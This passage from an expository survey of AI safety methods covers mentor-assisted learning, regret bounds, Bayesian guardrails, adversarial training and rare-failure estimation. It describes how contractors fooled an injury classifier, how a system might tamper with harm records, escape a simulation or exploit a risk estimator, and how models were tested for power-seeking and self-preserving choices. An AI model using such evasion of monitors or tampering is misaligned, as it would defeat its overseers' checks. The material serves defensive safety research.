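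*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) reduces the theoretical dependence on *w* by changing what makes a system ask. Its agent pursues rewards instead of imitating someone. The real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a reward of −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new. Whenever the expected value of its best plan falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over. Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them.

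The expected number of steps on which low expected value triggers a handover is at most

(L/(1 − γ)) ln(1/*w*),

where *w* is now the prior weight of the true environment and γ, a number below 1, sets how much the agent cares about later rewards. If L is 1,000, γ is 0.99 and *w* is one in a million, the limit is about 1.4 million steps. If *w* is one in a trillion, the limit only doubles, whereas a limit proportional to 1/*w* would increase a million times.

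In return, the agent never causes a sufficiently simple kind of event unless a mentor has caused it before. But L has to double for every extra bit needed to describe the event, and the limit on handovers doubles with it. For a catastrophe that takes 50 bits to describe, L must be at least a constant times 10¹⁵. The agent avoids harmless new events as well as harmful ones, and no computer can run it exactly. It also needs the true environment to have some prior weight, unlike the learner in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), which asks a mentor without relying on a Bayesian prior.

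## Bounding the total chance of catastrophe

A system that avoids catastrophe with probability 0.9999 at each step has only a 0.9999^100,000, or about 0.005%, chance of avoiding it for 100,000 steps. Christiano's system would take that many steps in a day. Yet the average loss is only 0.01% per step, much less than the 0.2% that Hedge's regret bound allowed over a million rounds.

A regret bound adds up losses, so good steps can make up for bad ones. This doesn't work when an error is irreparable, so we have to multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step instead. To keep the total chance of catastrophe below 1% over a million steps, the average chance per step can be at most about one in 100 million.

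### Multiplicative regret

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) builds a model of online learning around this product. At each step, the learner receives an input and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff of an action is the probability that it does not cause a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Because each payoff is conditional on there being no earlier catastrophe, the product of the payoffs is the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, even if the risks at different steps are related.

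The learner never sees these payoffs. In practice, people can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. As in "knows what it knows" learning, the learner gets feedback only by asking.

Multiplicative regret compares the learner with the mentor:

regret = ln(mentor's chance of survival) − ln(learner's chance of survival).

A regret of 0.01 means that the learner's chance of survival is about 99% of the mentor's, and a regret of 0.5 means about 61%. Using logarithms makes this measure stricter than the plain difference between the two chances. If the mentor's chance of survival fell towards zero over a long run, the plain difference would too, however low the learner's chance was. Low regret still doesn't make the learner safe if the mentor is careless. Plaut and colleagues suggest that developers should perhaps avoid an application if nobody can find a mentor for it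 who is almost always safe.

The goal is for the total regret to approach zero as the number of steps T grows, while the learner asks for help on a shrinking share of steps. Ordinary online learning requires only the average regret to approach zero. A longer run can have a lower total risk, even though risks accumulate, because T is the planned length of the run and the learner adjusts its caution to it. A learner built for ten million steps is more careful from the first step than one built for a million.

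### Local generalization

The learner cannot find out which actions are dangerous by trying them, so it needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*. Let μ(*x*, *a*) be the chance of surviving action *a* on input *x*, and let *m*(*x*) be the mentor's action on *x*. For some number L and any two inputs *x* and *x′*,

|μ(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − μ(*x*, *m*(*x′*))| ≤ L × (distance between *x* and *x′*).

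The assumption is that copying what the mentor did on a similar input is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do now. If a doctor safely ignored a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, it is probably safe to ignore a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and location. If the danger jumps just above 3 mm, the assumption may fail when distance is the difference in millimetres, but it can still hold under another encoding that places the two spots far apart. The learner does not need the value of L and does not have to construct the encoding, but it must be able to measure how far a new input is from earlier ones.

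That requirement is demanding for questions in ordinary language, because adding "not" to a question can reverse the safe answer while leaving almost all the text the same.

### What happens without the assumption

Without local generalization, a single wrong action can mean certain catastrophe, so the learner must avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove that a learner cannot do this if it asks the mentor for help on a vanishing share of steps, even if the inputs are i.i.d. and the mentor's policy is a simple interval.

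To see why, suppose a million inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and we divide that range into 100,000 equal sections. The only safe action is B in one randomly chosen section and A in all the others. The mentor always knows which action is safe. A learner that asks the mentor 10,000 times can check at most 10,000 sections, so it has at least a 90% chance of missing the special one, where about ten inputs will fall. If the learner always chooses A in unchecked sections, the first of these inputs causes a catastrophe. If it ever tries B in an unchecked section, that section is almost certainly one where B causes a catastrophe. Its chance of catastrophe is therefore about 90%, and this approaches 100% on longer runs if the share of steps on which it asks keeps falling.

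Local generalization rules out this example, because the chance of survival cannot drop from 1 to 0 within such a narrow section. But small risks can still accumulate. In another theorem, Plaut and colleagues prove that even with local generalization and a mentor who never causes a catastrophe, any learner that asks the mentor for help on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case.

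The construction again divides the range from 0 to 1 into *f* equal sections, but now a separate coin flip decides which of two actions is safe in each. The other action is harmless at the edges of the section and most dangerous in the middle, where it causes a catastrophe with probability L/(2*f*). Both actions are safe at every boundary, so the safe action can switch there without breaking local generalization. An answer in one section therefore gives no information about any other.

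The number of sections has to be chosen carefully. With too few, the learner could ask about them all. With as many sections as steps, each mistake would cost so little that the total regret would stay near L/8. Plaut and colleagues set *f* to about √(QT), where Q is the number of questions the learner asks. Most sections then contain no question, so the learner is wrong about half the time, at an average cost of L/(4*f*). The total regret is roughly

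LT/(8*f*) = (L/8)√(T/Q).

With L equal to 1, a learner that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps has a regret of about 4. Although no single mistake in that run has more than a 0.002% chance of causing a catastrophe, this regret leaves the learner only a 2% chance of survival. If it asks 10,000 questions in 100 million steps, its chance of survival falls to about four in a million.

The failure in this example depends on how complicated the mentor's policy is, not on distribution shift, since the inputs are i.i.d. and the payoffs never change. A policy class that can describe the mentor must allow every pattern of safe actions across the sections, so its VC dimension is *f*, which grows without limit as T does.

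### Hedge with questions about unfamiliar inputs

Plaut and colleagues' algorithm works if the mentor's policy belongs to a simpler class. The class must have either finite Littlestone dimension, in which case the inputs can come in any order, or finite VC dimension, in which case the inputs must be *smooth*. Inputs are smooth if an opponent can choose the distribution of each one but cannot concentrate it too heavily on any small set. In both cases, a finite list of policies can stand in for the whole class.

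The algorithm runs Hedge on this list, with two reasons to ask the mentor:

- At random steps, it asks regardless of the input and uses the answer to update Hedge's weights.
- At every step, Hedge proposes an action, and the algorithm looks for the nearest earlier input on which it had asked because of unfamiliarity and the mentor had chosen that same action. If this input is too far away, it asks again.

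Suppose Hedge proposes ignoring a 3.1 mm spot. If the mentor has ignored a 3 mm spot, the algorithm follows the proposal. If the mentor sent the only similar spot on record for a biopsy, the algorithm asks the mentor, even though the input is familiar.

Random questions to the mentor let Hedge learn the mentor's policy, which limits the number of mistakes. Questions about unfamiliar inputs limit the harm from each mistake, because the learner only takes an action that the mentor chose on a nearby input. Up to a constant, the regret is at most the number of mistakes times the largest harm from a single mistake.

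For inputs with *n* dimensions, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the best balance gives

- regret on the order of T^(−1/(2*n*+1)), and
- questions on the order of T^((4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)).

The learner never observes payoffs, so its behaviour cannot depend on them. The same run therefore satisfies the regret bound for every definition of catastrophe that is consistent with local generalization, so nobody has to specify a definition.

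### The cost of dimension

Over a million steps in one dimension, these formulas give a regret of about 0.01 and about 100,000 questions. The algorithm treats an input as familiar if it is within 0.0001 of a suitable earlier one. It makes about 100 mistakes, each with at most about a 0.0001 chance of causing a catastrophe. Most of the questions are random checks, since covering the range from 0 to 1 with answers 0.0001 apart takes only about 10,000 questions.

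In ten dimensions, the learner asks about 720,000 questions, one on 72% of steps. Its regret is still about 0.5, and it has only about 60% of the mentor's chance of survival. Covering a ten-dimensional cube at the same spacing would take 10⁴⁰ answers, so the learner has to treat an input as familiar even when it is up to about 0.27 away from one it has asked about. It makes only about two mistakes, but each can have a 27% chance of causing a catastrophe.

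The regret and the rate of asking fall very slowly as the run gets longer. In ten dimensions, T would have to be 10⁴² to bring the regret down to 0.01, and the learner would still ask on one step in ten. Christiano's person can answer once in 100,000 steps. Even in one dimension, the learner asks that rarely only if the planned run is 10³⁰ steps long.

We have ignored factors that make these figures worse. The full regret bound also grows in proportion to L, to the dimension of the policy class and to the logarithm of T. For a million steps, that logarithm is about 14, which alone would raise the two regrets to about 0.14 and 7. With a regret of 7, the chance of survival is less than 0.1% of the mentor's. The algorithm is also slow, because it updates a weight for every policy on its list. For intervals in the one-dimensional example, the list may contain 170 billion policies.

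Plaut and colleagues give a simpler algorithm with explicit constants for inputs that are single numbers. The algorithm covers mentors whose action changes only a few times along the range, including those who take one action inside an interval and another outside it, even if an opponent chooses every input. The learner divides the range into narrow buckets, asks the mentor once in each bucket where an input falls, and repeats that answer there. After using a bucket a set number of times, it splits the bucket in half. The half containing the input it asked about keeps the answer, and the learner asks again only if an input falls in the other half.

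Suppose the learner runs for a million steps, the buckets start about 1/31,600 wide, inputs lie between 0 and 1, L is 1 and the mentor is perfectly safe. If the mentor takes one action inside an interval and another outside it, the total chance of catastrophe is at most 0.6%, and the learner asks the mentor at most 158,000 times. An opponent can force an ordinary online learner to make any number of mistakes on this kind of rule. This learner may also make many, but only in buckets where the mentor's action changes, and each adds little to the total chance of catastrophe.

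Whether a similar guarantee exists for every class with a finite VC dimension when an opponent chooses the inputs is still an open question.

### Irreversible environments

So far, the learner's only aim has been to avoid catastrophe, and the bounds have compared its actions with the mentor's on the same inputs. In many tasks, the learner also has a goal to achieve, and its actions determine which inputs it sees next. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the method to these tasks.

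The paper's "Heaven or Hell" problem illustrates the difficulty. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner has no way to know which is which, so it cannot safely try either. Earlier theory usually avoided this problem by assuming that the environment resets periodically or that the learner can always get back to where it was.

Regret here compares the rewards of two runs from the same starting state, one by the learner and one by the mentor. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the learner to Hell, the learner's regret grows with every later step. As with policy regret, the learner gets no credit for acting as well as possible in a state it should never have entered.

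The central result is that any algorithm with a small enough total regret for catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. Roughly, if the learner's chance of ending up somewhere bad is 3 percentage points higher than the mentor's, and a run can earn at most T, the learner earns at most about 0.03T less than the mentor. The proof relies on the guarantee holding for every definition of catastrophe at once, including definitions built from the environment's transition probabilities. It also needs a version of local generalization in which copying the mentor's action from a similar state leads to similar next states.

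The regret and the number of questions both grow as T^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)), again ignoring constants and logarithms. Over a million steps in one dimension, the learner asks roughly 32,000 questions and loses about 3% of the maximum reward. In ten dimensions, it asks roughly 534,000 questions and loses about 53%.

Plaut et al. write that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs what amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has. They also suggest starting from a set of recorded examples, so that the mentor's answers do not have to cover the whole space of inputs.

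### Learners without a mentor

A mentor may be too expensive or too slow to consult. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2026) studies how to reduce calls to an expert when inputs are i.i.d., but its learner can still make them. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) removes the mentor.

The learner already has a policy that works well on familiar inputs. On each new input, it either commits (follows the policy) or abstains. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0, while committing gives a reward of at most 1 but can cause an arbitrarily large loss. The learner observes a noisy version of the reward when it commits and learns nothing when it abstains, whereas in KWIK learning the learner gets answers by abstaining.

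Liaw and Plaut measure how unfamiliar an input is by its distance from a central point, where committing is known to be beneficial. The reward for committing can change by at most L per unit of distance. They prove two impossibility theorems.

One theorem shows that a learner that always commits on its first input can have infinite expected regret. Suppose committing at distance *r* gives a reward of 1 − *r*, and the probability that an input is at least *r* away is 1/*r*, for every *r* above 1. The learner has a one in 1,000 chance of losing about 1,000 or more, a one in a million chance of losing about a million or more, and so on. Each tenfold range of distances adds about the same amount to the expected loss, so the total is infinite. The theorem applies to the many standard algorithms for learning from rewards that begin by trying every option once. Waiting a fixed number of steps before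 committing, or committing only with some fixed probability, does not help.

The other theorem shows that caution can also fail. Suppose every input in a run of a million steps is a million units from the centre. Committing either earns a reward of 1 every time or loses 999,999 every time, and the learner can find out which only by committing. If it never commits, it misses a million units of reward in the good case, and if it commits even once, it loses at least 999,999 in the bad case. If the two cases are equally likely, its expected regret is at least about half a million whatever it does. In general, no algorithm can guarantee that regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, T, when all the inputs are this unfamiliar.

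For i.i.d. inputs from a fixed distribution, Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm whose average regret does approach zero. It abstains on every input farther than ln T from the centre. It divides the remaining region into small cells and commits in each cell until the rewards show that committing there is harmful. The regret is at most on the order of

T^((*n*+1)/(*n*+2)) (ln T)^(*n*+1) + T × Pr(distance ≥ ln T).

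This is a weak guarantee for runs of realistic length. Even in one dimension, with constants ignored and L set to 1, the first term is about 1.9 million for a million steps, while a learner that always abstained would have regret of at most one million. The first term falls below T only for runs of more than about 25 million steps.

The algorithm also learns by making harmful mistakes. Within its trusted region, a single mistake can cause a loss of about L ln T, or 14 units when L is 1 and T is a million steps. That is acceptable if later rewards can make up for it. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable for every T, because later rewards in a long enough run can make up for any fixed loss. If the first mistake could kill someone, the trusted region would have to exclude every input on which that was possible, and the algorithm has no safe way to find those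 inputs.

### The most alarming plausible hypothesis

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail that estimates the risk of each action another system is about to take and rejects the action if the risk is too high. This approach uses neither a distance measure nor a mentor.

The method is like consulting a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. Suppose 100 members have theories that fit the data equally well. Ninety-nine predict that an action will do no harm, and one predicts a 50% chance of harm. The average prediction is 0.5%, so a guardrail that used the average and a limit of 1% would allow the action. But the member who predicts harm may be right. The highest prediction, 50%, cannot be lower than the correct member's, whoever that is.

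Some theories fit the data better than others, so the guardrail weights them and selects a plausible set in the same way as the Bayesian imitator of Cohen and colleagues. A smaller α keeps more theories in the set. The guardrail then uses the highest risk that any theory in the set predicts.

The true theory must stay in this set. Misleading data can lower its weight, but large falls are unlikely because the data come from the true theory. One divided by the true theory's weight never increases on average, so the chance that this quantity ever grows to 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price that nobody can expect to profit from. If the price had more than a 1% chance of rising a hundredfold, someone could buy the share, sell if it rose that far, and make a profit on average.

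If the true theory has prior weight *w* and α is less than δ*w*, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk of every action is at most the highest risk that any plausible theory predicts for it. This holds at all times and for data from any source, including data that depend on the system's own actions. If *w* is one in 1,000 and δ is 1%, α must be below one in 100,000.

For i.i.d. data, Bengio and colleagues prove a similar result that does not require choosing α. The guardrail multiplies each theory's weight by the risk that theory predicts, and uses the prediction of the theory with the highest product. After enough observations, this prediction is never below the true risk. But the theorem doesn't specify how many observations are enough, so developers cannot tell when the bound starts to hold.

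### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a game with ten possible actions. Each action has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features earn reward. The agent begins with 1,024 possible lists and uses noisy rewards to narrow them down. If a reward exceeds a threshold, an explosion ends the game, so the actions with the highest rewards are also the most dangerous. Each game lasts at most 25 steps, and the results are averaged over 10,000 games.

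With a low α, the guardrail prevented most explosions but rejected almost every action, so the agent earned little. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, explosions were frequent, and it usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true chance of an explosion was 50%. At intermediate values of α, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged the theories' predictions, sometimes better and sometimes worse. A guarantee with δ at 1% would require an α below about one in 100,000 here, since each of the 1,024 lists starts with equal weight.

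The game also shows that limiting the risk of each action does not necessarily keep the total risk low. Bengio and colleagues gave one guardrail the true theory, so its risk estimates were exact. When it allowed any action with a risk of up to 10%, the agent still died often. If each of 25 actions carries a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%. The theorem bounds the risk of each action separately, so developers who want to bound the total must set a lower limit per action when there are more actions. For a total of 1% over a million actions, the limit is again about one in 100 million. A single plausible theory that predicts a risk slightly above that limit is then enough to block an action.

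Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might reduce it. Calculating the weights and finding the most alarming plausible theory are also intractable for realistic sets of theories. A neural network could approximate both, but the system proposing actions might then learn to find ones whose risk the network underestimates.

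The method offers some protection against a system that tampers with the record of harm. One theory may predict when harm occurs, and another may predict when someone records it. As long as the records are accurate, both theories fit the data equally well, so both are likely to remain plausible if α is small enough. If tampering is harmful under the first theory, the guardrail can reject the initial attempt to tamper, before the records become unreliable.

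### What each method does with a new question

Suppose Plaut and colleagues' learner has answered only questions about household budgets, and someone asks whether it is safe to walk through floodwater. The learner asks the mentor because no earlier question is close enough. This protects the user if the mentor knows the answer and can give it in time. But if the learner had also seen a question about walking to the shops, and the distance measure wrongly placed the floodwater question near it, the learner might copy the mentor's earlier answer.

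Bengio and colleagues' guardrail can allow an answer to a completely new kind of question if every plausible theory predicts little harm. It needs no measure of similarity, but the true theory must be among its candidates, with enough prior weight for the chosen α. If none of the candidate theories accounted for fast-moving water, they would all predict that the walk is safe.

When Liaw and Plaut's learner abstains, their model treats this as safe and assigns a reward of 0. But getting no answer may also be dangerous for someone who has to decide whether to leave a flooding house.

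## Searching for catastrophic errors before deployment

Developers can try to find and remove catastrophic errors before anyone relies on a system. During testing, a wrong prediction harms nobody, and people have time to check it. By contrast, a system that asks for help during use needs someone who can answer in time, and one that abstains may leave people without an answer they need.

### What a clean test record proves

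The simplest approach is to try the finished system on random inputs and count its failures. If it fails on a share *p* of all inputs, the probability that it passes *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This probability is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 is about −3. After *n* trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. This limit is the PAC bound for a class that contains only one rule.

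Showing that a system's failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. A system with a failure rate of one in a million would make an error about every ten days if it answered 100,000 questions a day. Showing that a system meets our earlier target of one error in ten million predictions takes 30 million trials without a failure, and a person who checked one prediction a day would need 82,000 years. A single failure in *n* trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/*n* to 4.7/*n*. If developers then retrain the system to correct the failure, they have to start the trials again, because the old ones tested a different system.

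The trials must also come from the distribution the system will face after deployment. In the earlier example, flood questions rise from one in 10,000 to half of all questions. Three million trials drawn before the shift would include only about 300 flood questions, and 300 trials without an error show only that the error rate on such questions is below 1%. After the shift, the system could still make 500 errors a day.

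### Learning with catastrophes

Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) describes a setting in which developers can search for failures instead of waiting for them to occur by chance. An agent goes through a series of episodes. Each episode produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of what the agent observed and did. For a system that predicts a person's answers, a transcript can be just one question and the predicted answer.

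During training, developers can show any transcript to an *oracle*, which determines whether it is catastrophic. The oracle might be a quality analyst or the person whose answers the system predicts. It can judge invented transcripts as well as real ones, so training can begin before the system receives its first real question. After deployment, there is no time to consult the oracle, and a single catastrophic transcript means the algorithm has failed.

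Christiano judges an algorithm separately by its probability of causing a catastrophe and by its total reward if it does not cause one, so good answers to ordinary questions cannot make up for a catastrophic answer. The reward only has to match that of the best policy among those in a comparison class that never make a catastrophic decision, so the agent does not have to compete with reckless policies that earn more.

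With unlimited access to the oracle, developers can "harden" any competent online learner. Before each real episode, they do the following:

1. Run the learner in every possible environment and show the transcripts to the oracle.
2. If a transcript is catastrophic, add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and return to step 1. Otherwise, begin the real episode.

This loop always ends, because the number of corrections is at most the time the learner needs to learn the best catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of real episodes. The method doesn't assume anything about how common each input is, because the search covers rare inputs such as floods as thoroughly as common ones such as household budgets.

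But the search takes time exponential in the length of the input. Even if every input were a single question of 100 binary digits, there would be about 10³⁰ possible questions. A computer that tried a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all.

The oracle is also hard to provide. Christiano thought a human might be enough for weak systems, but a powerful system could take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a human judge. He suggested judging with a team of humans and AI that is more competent than the system being trained.

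### What the environment may do

Christiano assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. In a comment on Christiano's post, Rohin Shah called this assumption somewhat strong. Suppose the environment can do anything computable, and the oracle judges a transcript only by what the agent observes. Then for any observations the oracle would label catastrophic, some environment produces them regardless of the agent's actions. If any report of a drowning counts as a catastrophe, no policy is safe, because people can drown no matter what the system tells them.

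Shah concluded that developers must either limit what the environment can do or have the oracle consider the agent's actions as well. An oracle that considers actions could label it catastrophic to tell someone that deep floodwater is safe, without counting the flood as the system's error. Shah suspected that this oracle would test whether the agent's actions would *knowably* cause something bad. If so, developers would be aiming for "robust corrigibility", roughly a system that reliably helps its overseers and accepts correction. Catastrophes could still happen with such a system.

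Christiano's description largely fits this version. He wanted the oracle to label a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and people could expect it to handle the observations it received. Terrible outcomes can therefore still happen under the guarantee, as long as they don't result from terrible decisions.

### Adversarial training

Christiano replaces the exponential search with a second learner, the adversary, which plays the part of the environment. Before each real episode, the agent and the adversary play a series of games. If a game ends in a catastrophic transcript, the adversary gets a reward of +1, the agent gets −1, and the series starts again. If not, the adversary gets −1. The real episode begins once the adversary has failed a set number of times in a row. This is a form of adversarial training, in which developers train a system on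 inputs that an adversary chooses to make it fail.

The hope is that if the adversary cannot cause a catastrophe, the real environment cannot either. Failed attacks are weak evidence for this. If an adversary with a fixed strategy fails 3,000 times in a row, its success rate is probably below one in 1,000, by the 3/*n* rule. The rule does not cover questions that the adversary never asks. Christiano did not think adversarial training could work on its own, but he hoped to combine it with other techniques.

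### Sampling from a guess about the danger

*Online Learning 2*, a post based on an idea of Jessica Taylor's, calculates how much less testing developers need if they have a rough idea of where the danger lies. It uses a bandit problem, in which a learner tries several options, called arms, to find the best one. Here each arm is a policy. In an exploration phase, the learner can safely try dangerous arms because the situations are simulated or humans evaluate the outputs without acting on them. The learner must then choose one arm for real use.

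On input *x*, arm *i* earns a reward R(*x*, *i*) between 0 and *b* and has a probability C(*x*, *i*) of causing a catastrophe. Its payoff is

R(*x*, *i*) − C(*x*, *i*)/τ,

where τ is the risk tolerance. If *b* is 1 and τ is one in a million, a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe cancels out the largest possible reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must find an arm whose average payoff is within ε of the best.

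A standard algorithm that samples ordinary inputs needs a number of trials proportional to

K(*b* + 1/τ)² ln(1/δ)/ε²,

where K is the number of arms. With ten arms, an ε of 0.1 and a δ of 5%, this expression is about 3 × 10¹⁵. The number is so large because a single payoff can be as low as minus one million, and the inputs that produce such payoffs may be very rare.

Taylor's idea is to sample dangerous inputs separately. For each arm *i*, let *q*_i be the distribution of the inputs on which its catastrophes would occur. The developers do not know *q*_i, but they have a guess, *q̂*_i. The guess must contain a *grain of truth*, which means that for some known number *a*, and for every arm and every input,

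*q̂*_i(*x*) ≥ *q*_i(*x*)/*a*.

Suppose an arm is safe except that it always gives a deadly answer to one question, which makes up one in ten million inputs. Random testing would take about ten million trials to reach that question. If the developers' guess gives it a probability of 1%, then *a* can be 100, and the question comes up about once in 100 samples. The question is then 100,000 times as common in the samples as in real use, so the learner must correct for this with a technique called importance sampling. It divides the penalty of one million by 100,000 and records a penalty of 10. Averaged over all the samples, the penalty is 0.1, the same as in real use.

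The method also limits each corrected penalty to *a*(ε + *b*), which is 110 in this example. Suppose the deadly question makes up one in 1,000 inputs instead. The corrected penalty would then be 100,000, and the limit reduces it to 110. But the question still comes up in 1% of the samples, so the average penalty is 1.1, more than the largest reward an arm can earn. The arm's average payoff is at most −0.1, so it loses to any completely safe arm, which has a payoff of at least 0. The post assumes that such an arm exists and proves that the limit never makes a dangerous arm look better than it should by enough to be chosen. The number of trials is now proportional to

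K(*b* + *a*(ε + *b*))² ln(1/δ)/ε².

With *a* at 100, this is about 37 million instead of 3 × 10¹⁵, and it does not depend on τ.

According to a comment on the post, the dependence on *a*² is almost certainly unnecessary. Developers who only want to know whether an arm can ever fail need far fewer trials. If each input either always causes a catastrophe or never does, an arm that can fail must fail on at least 1/*a* of the guessed inputs. With *a* = 100, about 300 samples without a catastrophe are therefore enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the arm never fails.

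This strong conclusion depends on the grain of truth. If nobody thinks of floodwater, the guess may give flood questions a probability of zero. Then no value of *a* satisfies the assumption, and 300 clean samples provide no evidence about floods. According to the post, finding a guess that works for every arm and every input may be very difficult. The learner must also know how common each input will be in use, or it cannot correct the penalties. Exploration is no longer safe if a system can escape its simulation. A sequel, *online learning 3 adversarial bandit learning with catastrophes*, calls the model oversimplified, partly because the learner's examples come from a fixed distribution.

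### An experiment with injuries in stories

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, tested adversarial training in a project that Christiano had proposed. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used injuries in fiction as a harmless stand-in for catastrophes. The system received three sentences of a story and had to write the next one without introducing an injury to any character. A language model proposed sentences, and a classifier rejected those that seemed too likely to contain an injury. Any injury that the classifier let through counted as a catastrophe.

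Human contractors acted as the oracle and did most of the adversary's work. The team first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled excerpts, most of them without injuries, and then attacked it in three rounds. In the first round, contractors wrote excerpts containing injuries that the classifier missed. In the second, a language model paraphrased these examples. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words in an excerpt and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's score. The team trained new classifiers on the examples from each round.

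Adversarial training roughly doubled the time it took to find a failure. With the tool, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without it, they needed 20 and 44 minutes. At 26 minutes per failure, one person could still find about 18 in an eight-hour day.

On ordinary text, the training made no measurable difference. Among about 100,000 new excerpts, 2,447 contained an injury. The original and final classifiers each missed two of these, and an intermediate version missed three. With two misses, the 95% upper limit on the share of injuries that a classifier misses is about 0.26%. To show that this share was below one in a million, testers would need to run a classifier on about three million injuries without a miss. Since only 2.4% of the excerpts contained an injury, people would have to label more than 120 million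 excerpts to find that many.

Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of the reliability to a strict threshold. The classifier rejected any sentence to which it assigned more than about a 0.2% probability of containing an injury. It also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, but this hardly affected the quality of the stories, because the language model could propose another sentence. A system that predicts a person's answer can't choose a different answer, so a threshold this strict would make it abstain often.

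The classifier also still missed obvious injuries. After publication, a researcher spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a sentence that explicitly described a character's violent death. The classifier gave it only a 0.10% chance of containing an injury. The team concluded the project had fallen well short of its goal and suspected the classifier had partly learned to recognize the contractors' style of attack. But the classifier was small, and the team had updated it only once while collecting examples with the tool. The experiment therefore doesn't show that adversarial training would fail with a larger model and more frequent updates.

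### Forecasting failures from a small test

A language model can give different outputs to the same query, so a query that produced a safe answer in testing may produce a harmful one later. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this variation to predict failures before they happen. For each test query, they estimate the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's output shows some unwanted behaviour. They then study how the highest of these probabilities increases with the number of queries.

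Suppose the highest elicitation probability *p* is one in nine million among 100 queries and about one in 3,000 among 1,000 queries. A developer who drew one output from each query would probably see no failure, but −ln *p* has fallen from 16 to 8. If it halves again with every tenfold increase in the number of queries, the highest *p* will be about 2% among 10,000 queries and about 14% among 100,000.

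To make such forecasts, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the number of queries, and fit a straight line. Extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in random samples, shows that this relationship is approximately linear for a broad family of distributions.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. They also forecast how often models would choose power-seeking or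 self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions, with an average error of 5 percentage points for the worst query.

The method can also forecast the total risk over many queries, which can be high even if no single query is very dangerous. But a tenfold error, which could make a true chance of 10% appear as 1%, matters a great deal when the stakes are high.

The method also assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. A forecast based on questions about household budgets would be of little use for questions about floods. Jones and colleagues did not study distribution shift, and they note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

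Developers can estimate the risk of a particular query with less computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that makes an unsafe version of the model by changing its activations, the numbers that a network computes internally. The method draws 1,000 outputs from this version and uses importance sampling to estimate how often the original model would give harmful outputs. For example, if a harmful output has a probability of 1% in the unsafe version and one in a million in the original, each occurrence counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. The estimates generally agreed with those from brute-force sampling. But the method starts with a known query, so developers must still find the dangerous queries.

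### Estimating the chance of failures nobody has found

Developers can't train on a failure until a red team, the people or systems searching for failures, produces one. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on alignment theory, wants to estimate the probability of failures so rare that no search finds one. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* treats the red team as a random process that produces inputs. Even if the team never finds a failure, this process may have a small chance of producing one, and it may be possible to estimate that chance from the network's structure.

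Suppose a detector labels an action as catastrophic only when 20 internal features are all unusually strong. If each feature is strong on 1% of inputs and the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are strong together is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. Testers can measure how often each feature is strong with a few thousand samples, but they will never see a catastrophe. If the features always occur together, however, the probability is 1%, so an accurate estimate depends almost entirely on understanding how the features are related.

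Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared such methods on small language models. Each method estimated how often a random input would make a particular token the model's most likely output, for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. To check the estimates, Wu and Hilton ran the models on about four billion random inputs from each of eight distributions. One group of methods searched for inputs that produced the token and used importance sampling to correct for the rarity of those inputs. Another method split the activations from ordinary inputs into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs, so that 10,000 inputs gave 100 million combinations.

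*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) retested these methods on models with one, two and four layers. For the rarest tokens, the input searches often found nothing and returned an estimate of zero, a dangerous error in a safety test. Recombining activations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probabilities, partly because the two parts are not independent.

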